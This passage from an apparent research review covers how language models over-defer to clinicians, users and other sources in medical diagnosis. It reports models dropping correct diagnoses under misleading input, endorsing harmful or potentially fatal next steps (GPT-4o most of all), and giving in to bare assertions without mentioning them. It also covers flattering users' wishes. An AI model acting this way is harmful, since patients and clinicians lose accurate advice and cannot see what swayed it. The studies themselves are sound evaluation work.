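GPT-4o also overweighted opposing advice, but the ratios of 2.58 and 1.095 apply only to Gemma 3 12B. No direct replication seems to have appeared. In the closest later work, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues tested three small models on four-option questions. They added, for example, that a professor thought a particular answer was right. This raised the log-odds of that answer by roughly the same amount on average, whether its starting probability was 0.1 or 0.9. Bayes' rule predicts that pattern for a source of fixed reliability.

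The size of the change was wrong, though. With four options, advice that is right 25% of the time should have no effect, and advice that is always wrong should rule its answer out. Two of the models, Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4-E2B, still moved substantially towards the suggested answer when the prompt described the source as 25% or even 0% accurate. They did move away from an answer when the prompt stated that it was "not" correct, so they could respond to negative evidence when it was put more plainly. Larger models may be better at working out what a stated accuracy implies.

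### A minimum test set

A useful test needs cases on which the model's confidence is low, moderate and high. The tester can estimate that confidence from answer probabilities or repeated runs without advice, but should check it against known outcomes, since a model can repeatedly give the same wrong answer. Asking the model how sure it is may not work. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, questions whether such reports estimate the chance of being right.

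Each case should then appear without advice, with correct advice and with wrong advice, and the stated reliability of the advice should vary. Some of the advice should agree with the model, because Gemma treated agreement and disagreement differently. In open-ended diagnosis, another version of each case should name both the correct and the wrong diagnosis without saying who supports either. Fang and colleagues found that naming both in this way made three models 8 to 56 points more accurate than naming only the wrong one, perhaps because recognising a diagnosis is easier than thinking of it.

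If the tester scores final accuracy, the stated reliabilities must be true within the test. Advice described as 90% reliable should be right in nine cases out of ten, or the test will penalise models for believing the description. Comparing the model's confidence with the result of Bayes' rule avoids this problem. For a question with two possible answers, the model's confidence in its first answer after opposing advice should be:

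| Own confidence (p) | One source, r = 0.50 | One source, r = 0.70 | One source, r = 0.90 | Two independent sources, r = 0.70 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

The set also needs pairs of opinions that differ only in whether the second adviser copied the first or worked independently. A model that starts at 0.75 should end at 0.56 after a copied pair and 0.36 after an independent one. If it ends at 0.36 both times, it has counted one opinion twice, and if it ends at 0.56 both times, it has ignored an independent second opinion.

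## What models do with a clinician's reasoning

Lopez and colleagues gave models the same cases in three versions: with no opinion, with an expert's reasoning and with misleading reasoning. They used 61 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between January 2024 and January 2026, and cut each one off before the doctors in the article began to discuss the diagnosis. They tested eight models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-80B and Llama 3.3 70B. They ran several of these at different levels of reasoning, which made 21 variants. Each variant answered every version of every case 20 times.

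### Expert and misleading lists

In one case the correct diagnosis is pernicious anaemia, a disease in which the body cannot absorb vitamin B12. The expert version adds a list of possible diagnoses that includes pernicious anaemia, and next steps such as measuring vitamin B12. The misleading version omits pernicious anaemia from the list and adds next steps that an inexperienced clinician might propose, such as starting high-dose steroids or sending the patient home with iron tablets. In both versions, the prompt includes an instruction to do an independent analysis and not to mimic the clinician.

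The researchers then measured how often the correct diagnosis appeared anywhere in the model's own list, which was supposed to have three to seven entries. After expert reasoning, this rate was 20.4 percentage points higher on average, and the improvement was significant in all 21 variants. After misleading reasoning, it was 5.4 points lower. The drop was significant in 14 variants and largest for GPT-4o, at 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning had no drop. The correct diagnosis also ranked first more often in all 21 variants after expert reasoning, and significantly less often in 13 after misleading reasoning.

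This is a fairly mild test of over-deference, because the misleading clinician only leaves out the right diagnosis and never insists on a wrong one. The omission may matter because the model's list is short and the clinician's suggestions take up places on it. But the next steps changed too, so we can't tell from the experiment which change made the model do worse.

Some models may have seen the published cases during training, which could have made misleading reasoning less likely to sway them. On cases published before its training data ended, Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed the correct diagnosis 75% of the time alone and 76% after misleading reasoning. On newer cases, its rate fell from 66% alone to 58.5% after misleading reasoning. Each group has only about 30 cases, and GPT-5 with high reasoning showed the opposite pattern. Still, across the 17 model variants that the researchers could compare,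 the models given misleading reasoning listed the correct diagnosis 4.1 points less often on newer cases than on older ones. When the models worked alone, there was almost no gap. The loss may therefore be larger than 5.4 points for patients whose cases weren't in any model's training data.

### How often the clinician has to be right

By these averages, if a share q of clinicians' lists contain the correct diagnosis, showing the lists changes mean inclusion by 20.4q − 5.4(1 − q) points. The change is positive when q is above 5.4/25.8, or about 21%.

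The break-even point varies a good deal between models:

| Model | Correct diagnosis listed, alone | After expert reasoning | After misleading reasoning | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 91.7% | 26.8% | 46% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 75.5% | 95.8% | 65.1% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.5% | 87.4% | 27.3% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no extended thinking | 70.5% | 89.8% | 67.3% | 14% |
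| GPT-5, high reasoning | 82.5% | 96.8% | 80.8% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | 78.9% | 88.1% | 79.1% | 0% |

Whether a clinician's list helps also depends on the cases. Lopez and colleagues gave GPT-4o 92 lists from an earlier trial of clinicians working with AI. In that trial, 28 clinicians had written the lists for six cases based on real patients. The researchers classed 25 lists as misleading, because they lacked both the correct diagnosis and the steps needed to reach it, and the other 67 (73%) as expert. That share is well above GPT-4o's 46% break-even point, so the lists should have helped.

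GPT-4o's inclusion rate over all the runs fell from 98.5% to 89.3%. It had nearly always found the diagnosis in these cases without a list, so a bad list could hurt its answer much more than a good one could help. At these rates, about 98% of the lists would have to be good to keep the inclusion rate from falling. Most of the harm from misleading lists came from one case, where they cut inclusion from 90.0% to 2.2%. In another case it fell from 100% to 77.5%, and in three others misleading lists made no difference.

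Newer models may also have less to gain from a clinician's list. *KlinikeBench* (2026) tested models on 333 tasks in which they had to ask questions and use clinical tools before making a diagnosis. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 diagnosed 90.7% correctly and GPT-6 Astra 87.4%. The tasks differ from the journal's cases, but a model with 90.7% accuracy can gain at most 9.3 points from a list. If a misleading list still lowered its accuracy by 5.4 points, the break-even point would be at least 37%. It would be lower if newer models also resist misleading lists better, which these results don't measure.

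### When the model repeats the clinician's own idea

A model can gain those 20.4 points just by copying the correct diagnosis from the expert's list. Lopez and colleagues accept that they cannot distinguish copying from better reasoning. The difference matters because a clinician who has already thought of pernicious anaemia learns little from seeing it in the model's answer.

It makes more sense to count how often the correct diagnosis appears on at least one of the two lists. The model can raise this count only when the clinician's list lacks the diagnosis, and on average seeing such a list makes the model less likely to supply it. By this measure there is no break-even point, because the expert lists bring no gain to offset the loss from misleading ones.

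Suppose clinicians list the correct diagnosis in 60% of cases and GPT-4o's rates from the table hold. Showing GPT-4o the clinicians' lists raises the share of cases in which it lists the correct diagnosis from 57% to 66%. But the share in which either the clinician or GPT-4o lists it falls from 83% to 71%. A hospital that measured only GPT-4o's accuracy would conclude that sharing the lists had helped.

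Expert reasoning also moved the correct diagnosis to the top of the models' lists more often, which could help a clinician undecided between six possibilities. Copying the expert's list alone wouldn't explain this if the answer was further down that list, as it was in the anaemia case. But the expert's next steps may have revealed the answer. In that case, the expert asked for vitamin B12 levels and tests for autoimmune gastritis, a stomach disease that causes pernicious anaemia.

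Lopez and colleagues measured this uptake of the clinician's ideas, or content steering, as the share of the clinician's items that appeared in the model's answer with exposure minus the share that appeared without it. If a model names two of a clinician's six diagnoses without seeing the list and five after seeing it, its uptake is three out of six, or 50 percentage points. Average uptake of diagnoses ranged from 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro with low reasoning to 49 for Qwen3-80B-Instruct. With exposure, the share of runs that had at least three diagnoses in common with the clinician rose from 65.8% to 93.5%, and the share for next steps rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

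A model that adopts a clinician's diagnosis isn't always over-deferring, because a diagnosis is more probable if an expert listed it. The researchers took diagnoses only from the part of the answer that the model presented as its own analysis. The figures for next steps are harder to interpret, because the researchers searched the whole answer for those, and the prompt asked for a joint plan that credited each item to its source. The model may therefore have credited some of the shared steps to the clinician.

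### Repeating harmful next steps

The misleading versions contained 246 next steps that clinicians rated as potentially harmful, from mild harm to death. Lopez and colleagues counted a step as repeated only if the model endorsed it, not if the model mentioned it to reject it.

| Worst likely harm | Steps | Repeated at least once, mean of all variants | Repeated in most runs, mean of all variants | GPT-4o, at least once | GPT-5 high, at least once | Gemini 3 Pro high, at least once |
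|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 59 | 58.4% | 21.8% | 89.8% | 59.3% | 39.0% |
| Moderate | 99 | 54.6% | 23.0% | 87.9% | 48.5% | 34.3% |
| Severe | 61 | 41.0% | 9.7% | 90.2% | 37.7% | 31.1% |
| Death | 27 | 32.1% | 5.3% | 77.8% | 25.9% | 11.1% |

Most variants repeated dangerous steps less often than mild ones, so they were screening the suggestions to some extent. GPT-4o barely screened them, and endorsed 21 of the 27 potentially fatal steps at least once.

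The "at least once" figures exaggerate the clinician's influence, because a step counts even if it appears in only one of 20 runs, and the model might have suggested it anyway. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, repeated over a third of the mild and moderate steps at least once, but seeing the clinician's reasoning raised the share of harmful steps in an average run by only about half a percentage point. For GPT-4o, that share rose by 34.2 points. The figures for steps repeated in most runs are lower, which may be why Lopez and colleagues tried voting across runs as a remedy, alongside changes to the prompt.

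### When the clinician argues

A clinician who disagrees with the model may also argue back. To test this, Lopez and colleagues used runs in which the model's list of diagnoses included the correct one after it had seen the expert's reasoning. They asked the model to choose one diagnosis. If it chose wrongly, the clinician argued for the correct diagnosis. If it chose correctly, the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one.

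Each argument in the main comparison came with five reasons that fitted the case. Against pernicious anaemia, for example, the clinician proposed cold agglutinin disease, in which antibodies lead to the destruction of red blood cells, and cited an antibody test and the patient's enlarged spleen. The first column below is the correction rate, and the second is 100% minus the retention rate:

| Model | Accepts a correct argument | Accepts a wrong argument | Difference (points) |
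|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0% | 99.6% | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-80B-Instruct | 93.5% | 74.6% | 18.9 |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 40.7 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-80B-Thinking | 11.9% | 6.6% | 5.3 |

A clinician learns almost nothing when GPT-4o concedes, because it concedes to wrong arguments nearly as often as to correct ones. Its concession has a likelihood ratio of 100/97, or 1.03. For GPT-5 with reasoning, the ratio is about 4.2. If the clinician and the model were equally likely to be right, a concession from GPT-5 with reasoning would raise the clinician's chance of being right from 50% to 81%. But it seldom concedes, even to correct arguments, so a refusal would lower that chance only from 50% to 44%.

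GPT-5's correction rate fell from 86.4% without reasoning to 26.3% with it, while its retention rate rose from 54.3% to 93.8%. Lopez and colleagues describe this as growing dogmatism as reasoning increases. However, the reasoning variants all had correction rates between 26.3% and 27.5%, so the amount of reasoning seems to have made little difference among them. The variant without reasoning was a separate chat version of GPT-5, so differences in training may explain part of the gap.

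If either the clinician or the model is right in each disagreement, the chat version of GPT-5 will end up with more correct answers than the reasoning version when the clinician is right in more than about 40% of disagreements. Below that, the reasoning version does better. The threshold is approximate because each version faced arguments about its own mistakes, and one version's mistakes may have been harder to correct.

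In 20 of the 21 variants, the model accepted plausible wrong diagnoses more often than weak ones. GPT-4o still accepted 88.8% of the diagnoses that the experts in the published cases had set aside as a poor fit, and 78.5% of the diagnoses that only an inexperienced clinician would be likely to consider. Even if clinicians are usually right, a model should need more than a clinician's word to accept a diagnosis that the findings make improbable.

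### Assertions without reasons

Supporting reasons often made a wrong diagnosis more persuasive. GPT-5 without reasoning accepted 45.7% of the plausible wrong diagnoses when the clinician gave reasons, and 16.5% when the clinician only named the diagnosis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted fewer with reasons (42.9%) than without (73.9%). Claude Opus 4.5 also accepted fewer with reasons (33.9% against 44.2%), but this difference disappeared when it had a larger reasoning budget.

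Lopez and colleagues suggest that these Claude models may examine an argument critically when it includes reasons, but treat a bare assertion as authoritative. They didn't test this explanation. If they are right, a clinician who writes only "likely viral" could sway Claude Sonnet 4.5 more than one who also gives reasons, even though the reasons give the model more information.

Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, also found that bare assertions were powerful. They added one sentence to each of 8,627 exam-style medical questions. It either stated that a wrong option was correct or gave a made-up medical claim in its favour:

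| Model | Chose the wrong option after a bare assertion | Chose it after a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B | 73% | 63% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 21% |

This doesn't contradict the result for GPT-5. Lopez and colleagues added reasons to an assertion, while Linzmayer and Elhadad used a false claim instead of an assertion, so the model had to work out which option the claim supported. Neither result shows that reasons generally weaken an argument.

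For 1,153 of the questions, Linzmayer and Elhadad also checked whether the models mentioned the added sentence. GPT-5.4 did not mention the bare assertion in 87% of its visible answers, and 61% of the answers that omitted it gave the wrong option named in the assertion. The open models mentioned the sentence far more often in their reasoning traces, the working they write before answering. But companies usually withhold the full traces of their leading models, so a clinician who reads only the answer often can't tell that an earlier judgment influenced it.

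### Real clinical notes

Journal cases are tidier than hospital notes, and editors choose them partly because they are unusual. Studies that use real records often remove the clinician's diagnosis to test what the model can do alone. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* removed the admission diagnoses from the notes it used. *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* left out discharge letters so that the records contained no established diagnosis. These designs can't show how a model weighs a diagnosis already in the record. No study seems to have given the latest leading models the same real notes with and without the clinician's own diagnosis.

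The closest experiment may be in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026), which used records from 300 real hospital admissions. One model wrote two new versions of a passage in each record. The second version added a diagnosis that appeared nowhere else in the record, worded as an unresolved possibility. Another model then read the whole record and summarised the patient's stay.

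Gemma 4 26B, the main model tested, carried the added diagnosis into its summary in 24.6% of cases when that diagnosis often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it rarely does, though the difference could be due to chance. Five other models from the Gemma, Nemotron and Llama families had rates between 2.5% and 31.2%. Hospitals can download and run all six models themselves, so the results may not apply to the leading commercial models.

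The summaries nearly always kept the diagnosis as a possibility and hardly ever stated it as a fact. This may be appropriate, because a summary should tell its readers what the clinicians were considering. But a clinician who reviewed 24 of the cases judged that in 14 of them the record did not support the added diagnosis. Seven of those 14 diagnoses reached the summary, and the clinician thought five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. The summary also becomes part of the record, so the next reader may count the same guess twice.

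Models can also accept false advice in a real note. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a study in which researchers added one made-up recommendation to real discharge notes. In one note, the added advice was that patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus should drink cold milk, and several models treated this as ordinary medical guidance. According to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026), the study covered 20 models, and false advice in discharge notes misled them more often than false advice from social media. Giving a discharge note more weight than a social media post is generally sensible. Because all the added advice was false, we can't tell from the study whether the models gave the notes too much weight, but the cold milk example suggests that several models failed to check the advice against their medical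 knowledge.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a language model that checked clinicians' work for mistakes. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya between April and July 2025. For about half of them, the model read the clinician's notes during the visit and raised a red alert if something looked wrong or harmful. Treatment failed for 2.2% of these patients and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured the model, but the difference could have been due to chance.

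Experts reviewed 1,000 of the model's red-alert responses and rated 91.8% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The model could therefore challenge a clinician and usually give sensible advice. But these ratings cover only cases where it objected, so a model that missed most wrong diagnoses could have scored just as well. To find out how often it accepted a clinician's mistake, the experts would also have had to review notes that triggered no alert.

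## Which features of a judgment sway a model

An assistant could see the physician's "likely viral" credited to a consultant or a student, reworded as "definitely viral", repeated on three pages, or followed by a statement that two colleagues agree. By Bayes' rule, such a detail should matter only if it changes the judgment's likelihood ratio. The consultant's title should count if consultants are right about such fevers more often than students are, but a second copy of the same sentence should add nothing.

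### Who speaks

In ROUNDS, Fang and colleagues gave seven models 1,035 cases from medical exams and teaching collections, and revealed the findings over several turns. Once the model had named a diagnosis, the next message put forward a wrong one and asked the model to reconsider. In one version the wrong diagnosis came from several experienced clinicians, and in the other from several neighbours with no medical training. The table gives the share of final diagnoses that were correct:

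| Model | No advice | Wrong advice from neighbours | Wrong advice from clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 72.9% | 72.8% | 58.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 56.2% | 54.9% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.6% | 43.8% | 37.8% |
| MedGemma-27B | 61.4% | 61.8% | 25.0% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 44.7% | 40.6% | 20.9% |
| Med42-70B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 20.1% |
| Med42-8B | 46.2% | 42.3% | 7.7% |

The neighbours lowered a model's score by about four points at most, and the clinicians lowered it by 4.6 to 38.2 points more than the neighbours did. When GPT-5-mini replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one, the new diagnosis matched the clinicians' 88% of the time.

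Some of this extra trust is warranted. If three clinicians are each right 70% of the time and judge independently, their shared verdict should lower a model's confidence in a different answer from 0.80 to 0.24. The clinicians in this test were always wrong, so the drop in accuracy alone doesn't prove that the models deferred too much. A weak model also has more reason to defer than a strong one. But Qwen3-4B and Med42-8B both scored about 46% on their own, and after the clinicians' message one scored 38% and the other 8%, so it's unlikely that both gave the clinicians the right weight.

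The four MedGemma and Med42 models, which had extra medical training, showed the four largest gaps between clinicians and neighbours. Training on medical text may lead a model to give more weight to clinicians' judgments. However, the models also differ in other ways, and Fang and colleagues did not compare any model before and after its medical training.

The two messages also differed in wording. The clinicians had "independently reviewed this case" and "concluded" something, while the neighbours only agreed on what they thought. When both messages used the same wording, GPT-5-mini's gap was about half as large (64.9% against 71.8%).

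Models also respond to finer differences in rank. In *Who Endorsed It?* (2026), Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam attached endorsements to answers and varied the endorser from medical student to board-certified physician, from first-year law student to senior counsel, and from high-school student to professor. Endorsements from higher-ranking people helped the models more when correct and hurt them more when wrong. This is reasonable if higher-ranking people are more accurate, and the models had no other information to rely on. But the models also became more confident in their errors when a high-ranking source had misled them.

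Small models can give weight to speakers who deserve none. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues attributed the same suggested answer to a professor, a friend or a dog. The professor had the most influence, but the friend and the dog had nearly the same. In Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4-E2B, the dog's opinion raised the log-odds of the suggested answer by at least 2 on average, multiplying the odds by more than seven. In one run, the reasoning of a third model, SmolLM3-3B, included "the user is probably not an expert, but their dog is". Even a suggestion from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" multiplied the odds by about 1.5.

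How much a model was swayed depended on the question as well as the speaker. When the dog's answer swayed a model strongly on a question, the friend's usually did too, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89. The models may have treated any answer named in the prompt as a hint from the prompt's writer.

### How many agree

Fang and colleagues also described panels of five clinicians who disagreed. Between one and four of them backed the correct diagnosis, and the rest backed the wrong one. Naming the correct diagnosis might help a model by itself, so a control with three models separated that effect from the effect of the votes:

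| Advice | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-4B | Med42-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only the wrong diagnosis | 59.4% | 41.9% | 9.8% |
| Names both, gives no votes | 82.9% | 49.9% | 66.1% |
| 1 of 5 backs the correct one | 62.4% | 43.4% | 20.1% |
| 2 of 5 back it | 74.4% | 46.9% | 45.0% |
| 3 of 5 back it | 83.2% | 49.9% | 83.8% |
| 4 of 5 back it | 90.0% | 55.7% | 91.6% |

A model should consider the margin of a vote as well as which side won. If the clinicians are equally reliable and independent, opposing votes cancel out, so a three-to-two split carries as much evidence as one clinician, and a four-to-one split as much as three. With a reliability of 0.70 each, a model that starts with 0.80 confidence in a diagnosis should fall to 0.63 when the panel votes three to two against it, and to 0.24 when the panel votes four to one against it. All seven models in the main experiment became more accurate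 with each additional clinician who supported the correct diagnosis, even when the same side kept the majority.

The size of the effect is harder to judge. In the main experiment, the prompt said the clinicians had reviewed the case independently and then discussed it. Some may have changed their minds during the discussion, so the five votes could be much weaker evidence than five independent opinions, as in the theory of copied choices.

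The models could also decline to give a diagnosis. GPT-5-mini did so in 5.3% of cases without advice, in 15.4% when the panel split three to two for the wrong diagnosis, and in 9.2% when it split three to two for the correct one. Both splits were equally close, but GPT-5-mini's own diagnosis was usually correct, so a majority for the wrong diagnosis contradicted it more often and gave the model more reason to decline.

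The way a prompt presented the votes affected one model's accuracy, though it should make no difference. When four of five clinicians were wrong, Qwen3.8-27B was right in 46.0% of cases if one sentence summarised the votes and in 63.8% if each clinician spoke in turn. GPT-5-mini's accuracy hardly changed, at 64.0% and 65.5%. A line such as "four of five colleagues agreed" may therefore sway some models more than the five opinions it summarises.

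### How sure the speaker sounds

Lim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries*, told eight models that other physicians had rejected an answer to a medical exam question. The rejected answer was always correct. In the confident version the physicians "ruled out" the answer, and in the hedged version they thought it "might not be" right. The researchers also varied whether the physicians were experienced and whether the prompt called the model a medical assistant or a medical expert. Tone had the largest effect of the three, and the models made more errors after the confident version.

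A model should usually give more weight to a confident judgment, because people tend to hedge when they have reason to. Suppose a physician's "ruled out" is correct 95% of the time and their "might not be" 65% of the time. For a yes-or-no question, the likelihood ratios are 19 and about 1.9. A model that starts with a 0.80 probability that the patient has the condition should lower it to 0.17 after reading "ruled out" and to 0.68 after reading "might not be". But if a physician writes "ruled out" about everything, the phrase doesn't help the model estimate how likely a given judgment is to be right. Lim and colleagues tested only wrong opinions, so their results can't show whether the models gave tone too much weight.

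The wrong opinions reduced accuracy more on the harder of two question sets. This is partly appropriate, since a model should give up an answer more readily when it is less sure of it. GPT-4o was the most susceptible model. Some small open models lost little accuracy and occasionally got more answers right, perhaps because the misleading sentence mentioned the correct answer while rejecting it. All eight models are now old, and the ranking may not hold for current ones.

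Precise numbers can also make a claim sound well founded. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) gave six models four sources and varied the support for one source's claim. That source had the least influence of the four when it merely asserted the claim, and the most when it added a valid method and statistics. Statistics that could not be true had nearly the same effect. Technical jargon from the wrong field did not help, so sounding scientific was not enough on its own.

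All six models criticised the impossible figures when a prompt asked for a statistical review of the claim alone. When three other sources were present, they questioned the figures far less often, and even when they did, they usually still endorsed the source. An assistant may therefore pass a test of spotting bad evidence and still rely on that evidence during a different task.

### How often the claim appears

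A repeated claim deserves extra weight only if whoever repeated it also checked it. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), Schuster, Gautam and Markert measured which sources models prefer when the sources contradict each other, and then repeated one side's claim. Repetition reversed the earlier preferences, whether the prompt credited the claim to two sources or to the same source twice. Repetition from the same source moved the measure of preference by 30 points on average. Prompting the models to attend to credibility and repetition weakened the effect but did not consistently restore the original preferences.

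If a model responds to medical records in the same way, a copied "known migraine" will gain weight with each copy.

*Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of repeating findings rather than judgments. Nine models received the findings of a case one at a time, and after each one they either waited for more or committed to a diagnosis. At some point the researchers inserted either a repeat of an earlier finding or a clinically irrelevant sentence. Neither added information, so the model's next response should have been the same in both cases. It differed in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons. These figures don't show whether the repeated finding gained weight or the irrelevant sentence distracted the model, so they are weaker evidence about repeated judgments than the source-preference results.

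Putting the same early findings in a different order also changed 29.0% to 52.9% of the final outcomes. The rules of the test explain part of this, because the first diagnosis was final and a model that committed early never saw the remaining findings. But the outcomes also differed in many cases where the model waited for sufficient evidence under both orders, and where its probabilities for the ten candidate diagnoses at that point were nearly the same in one order as in the other.

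### Popularity and track record

A well-known source deserves more trust only to the extent that well-known sources are more accurate. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) separated popularity from reliability by choosing 132 news sites covering every combination of high, medium and low popularity with high and low reliability. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told the models what one of the sites had supposedly said, and asked again. The claims attributed to the sites ranged from a third of the true value to three times that value.

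The size of a model's revision correlated at 0.07 with the site's popularity and 0.03 with its reliability. The models relied on popularity about twice as much as on reliability, but they barely used either. Given the same question and the same distortion, they made the larger revision for the more reliable of two sites only 51% or 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Part of this indifference may be defensible. One of the questions was about the ratio of pupils to teachers in Angola in 1984, and a news site's general reputation is weak evidence of whether it has that figure right. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that credibility may depend on the claim, and *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) treats this as a core limitation of rating a source as a whole. The same applies to clinicians, since a surgeon's excellent record on appendicitis is weak evidence of how well the surgeon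 can diagnose a rash.

Ashkinaze and colleagues also looked for the cause by asking the models to rate each site before revising their answers. The ratings correlated at 0.41 with independent reliability scores, so they were roughly accurate. But the revisions correlated at only 0.46 with the models' own ratings, which means that the models often failed to act on them. Larger and newer models (the newest tested were GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini) were better at accepting claims that moved their answers closer to the truth, but no better at distinguishing reliable sites from unreliable ones.

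When a model is told a source's track record, it doesn't have to guess how reliable the source is. Shapira and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra) that a source was right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The source then gave a wrong answer to a question that the model could answer correctly. The models followed the source more often as its stated accuracy rose, as they should. Even the 20% source deserved some weight, because the questions have up to ten options. With ten options and evenly spread errors, that source's answer has a likelihood ratio of 2.25.

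A model can respond to a source's stated accuracy in the right direction but too weakly. For Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues' four-option questions, raising a source's stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should add 5.89 to the log-odds of the answer it names. In two small models, it added much less: 1.46 in Qwen 3.5-2B, about a quarter of the correct amount, and 0.40 in Gemma 4-E2B, about a fifteenth. Explicit warnings not to trust a quoted passage reduced its influence but left it well above zero. No comparable measurement seems to exist for the latest leading models.

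### The user as one source among several

Shapira and colleagues used the same kind of question to compare the user with other sources. The models followed an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, far more often than they followed the user. They were especially likely to accept an answer returned by a lookup tool. Most models were nearly as likely to accept an answer when the user merely said that a tool had given it. That is risky, because a user can misread a tool's output or make it up.

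In another version, a professor backed one wrong answer and the user backed a different one. When models gave up the correct answer, they sided with the professor more often than with the user. The researchers then swapped the two answers between the speakers, so the result doesn't depend on which answer was more tempting. However, the models followed "I believe the answer is B" from the user more often than the same opinion from a friend or a stranger.

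The user's influence also hardly changed when the model expected only a private grader to see its reply. To check that the models hadn't simply ignored this instruction, Shapira and colleagues quizzed them about it and added a points game in which the best move depended on whether the user would see the reply. They report that the models understood the instruction and used it when it was relevant. The result counts against the idea that models hide their real answer to please whoever will see it. It doesn't rule out that a model learned a habit of agreeing from users' ratings and follows it regardless of who will see the reply.

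Some results for two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, fit the updating explanation less well. In one test, users expressed a wish, such as that they would be pleased if the model said B. A wish is not evidence about a scientific fact, yet Llama gave up correct answers 57.7% of the time after such wishes, and 57.4% of the time after users stated a mistaken belief or doubted the answer. For Qwen, the figures were 73.6% and 51.3%. Over-weighting the user's evidence can't easily explain why wishes swayed the models at least as much as beliefs and doubts did.

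### Resisting bad claims and accepting good ones

Shapira and colleagues' main result is that models that follow the user more often also tend to follow a credible source more often. Claude Opus 5 seldom followed either (21% for the user and 27% for the source), while Claude Sonnet 5 usually followed both (78% and 98%). Attributing the assertion to a credible source raised adoption by 20 percentage points in Sonnet 5 but only 6 in Opus 5, so the model that looks more sycophantic also responded more to the source's credibility.

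Differences between models might just reflect how firmly each one holds its first answer, so the researchers changed the behaviour of single models with system prompts that warned against agreeing too readily with the user. The prompts did not mention experts, textbooks or tools, but they still made the models follow those sources less. The drop in following the user correlated with the drop in following these other sources, at 0.87 for the leading models and 0.90 for the open ones. The comparison for the open models also included a method that directly alters a model's internal activity.

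A developer who measured only how often the model gives in to users would count such a prompt as a success.

### Removing a thousand weights

To test whether the two behaviours share a cause inside the model, Shapira and colleagues removed some of the weights in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Weights are the billions of numbers a model learns in training and uses to compute its output. For each model, the researchers collected 512 examples in which it had given in to a user's unsupported belief or doubt. They estimated how much setting each weight to zero would reduce the probability of those responses. They then excluded the weights that mattered most for ordinary factual answers and for following instructions, and zeroed the 1,000 remaining weights with the largest estimated effect.

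On new questions, Llama gave up 37.5% of its correct answers under pressure from the user, down from 57.4%, and Qwen gave up 29.4%, down from 51.3%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size and location had almost no effect. Performance on other tasks stayed close to the original, though Qwen lost a few points on a broad test of academic knowledge.

No example with an outside source had played any part in choosing the weights, but the models also became less responsive to such sources. The table shows how far an assertion raised the log-odds of the answer it named:

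| Assertion | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User names a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Reliable source names a wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| User names the correct answer | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
| Reliable source names the correct answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

Llama lost 53% of its response to reliable corrections but only 35% of its response to users' mistakes, which is a bad result. Qwen did better, losing 25% and 42% respectively. The harm done by reducing sycophancy in this way therefore differs between models.

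Some of the lost response was not worth keeping. On a four-option question, a source that is right 90% of the time warrants a rise of about 3.3. Before the removal, Llama's response to a reliable correction was nearly twice that, and Qwen's was more than seven times that. Some of the reliable sources were textbooks and encyclopedias, which may deserve more than 3.3, but hardly 25. Llama also responded almost as strongly to an unsupported user as to a reliable source, so it barely distinguished between them.

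The experiment supports the causal claim that some of the same weights help produce both sycophancy and useful updating in these two models, because the researchers changed the weights and then observed both behaviours. The overlap is partial. When the researchers repeated the selection with examples from reliable sources, 30% of the chosen weights in Qwen and 39% in Llama were the same as before. The overlap was 70% and 85% with fresh examples of sycophancy, and about 1% when they selected weights for recalling facts.

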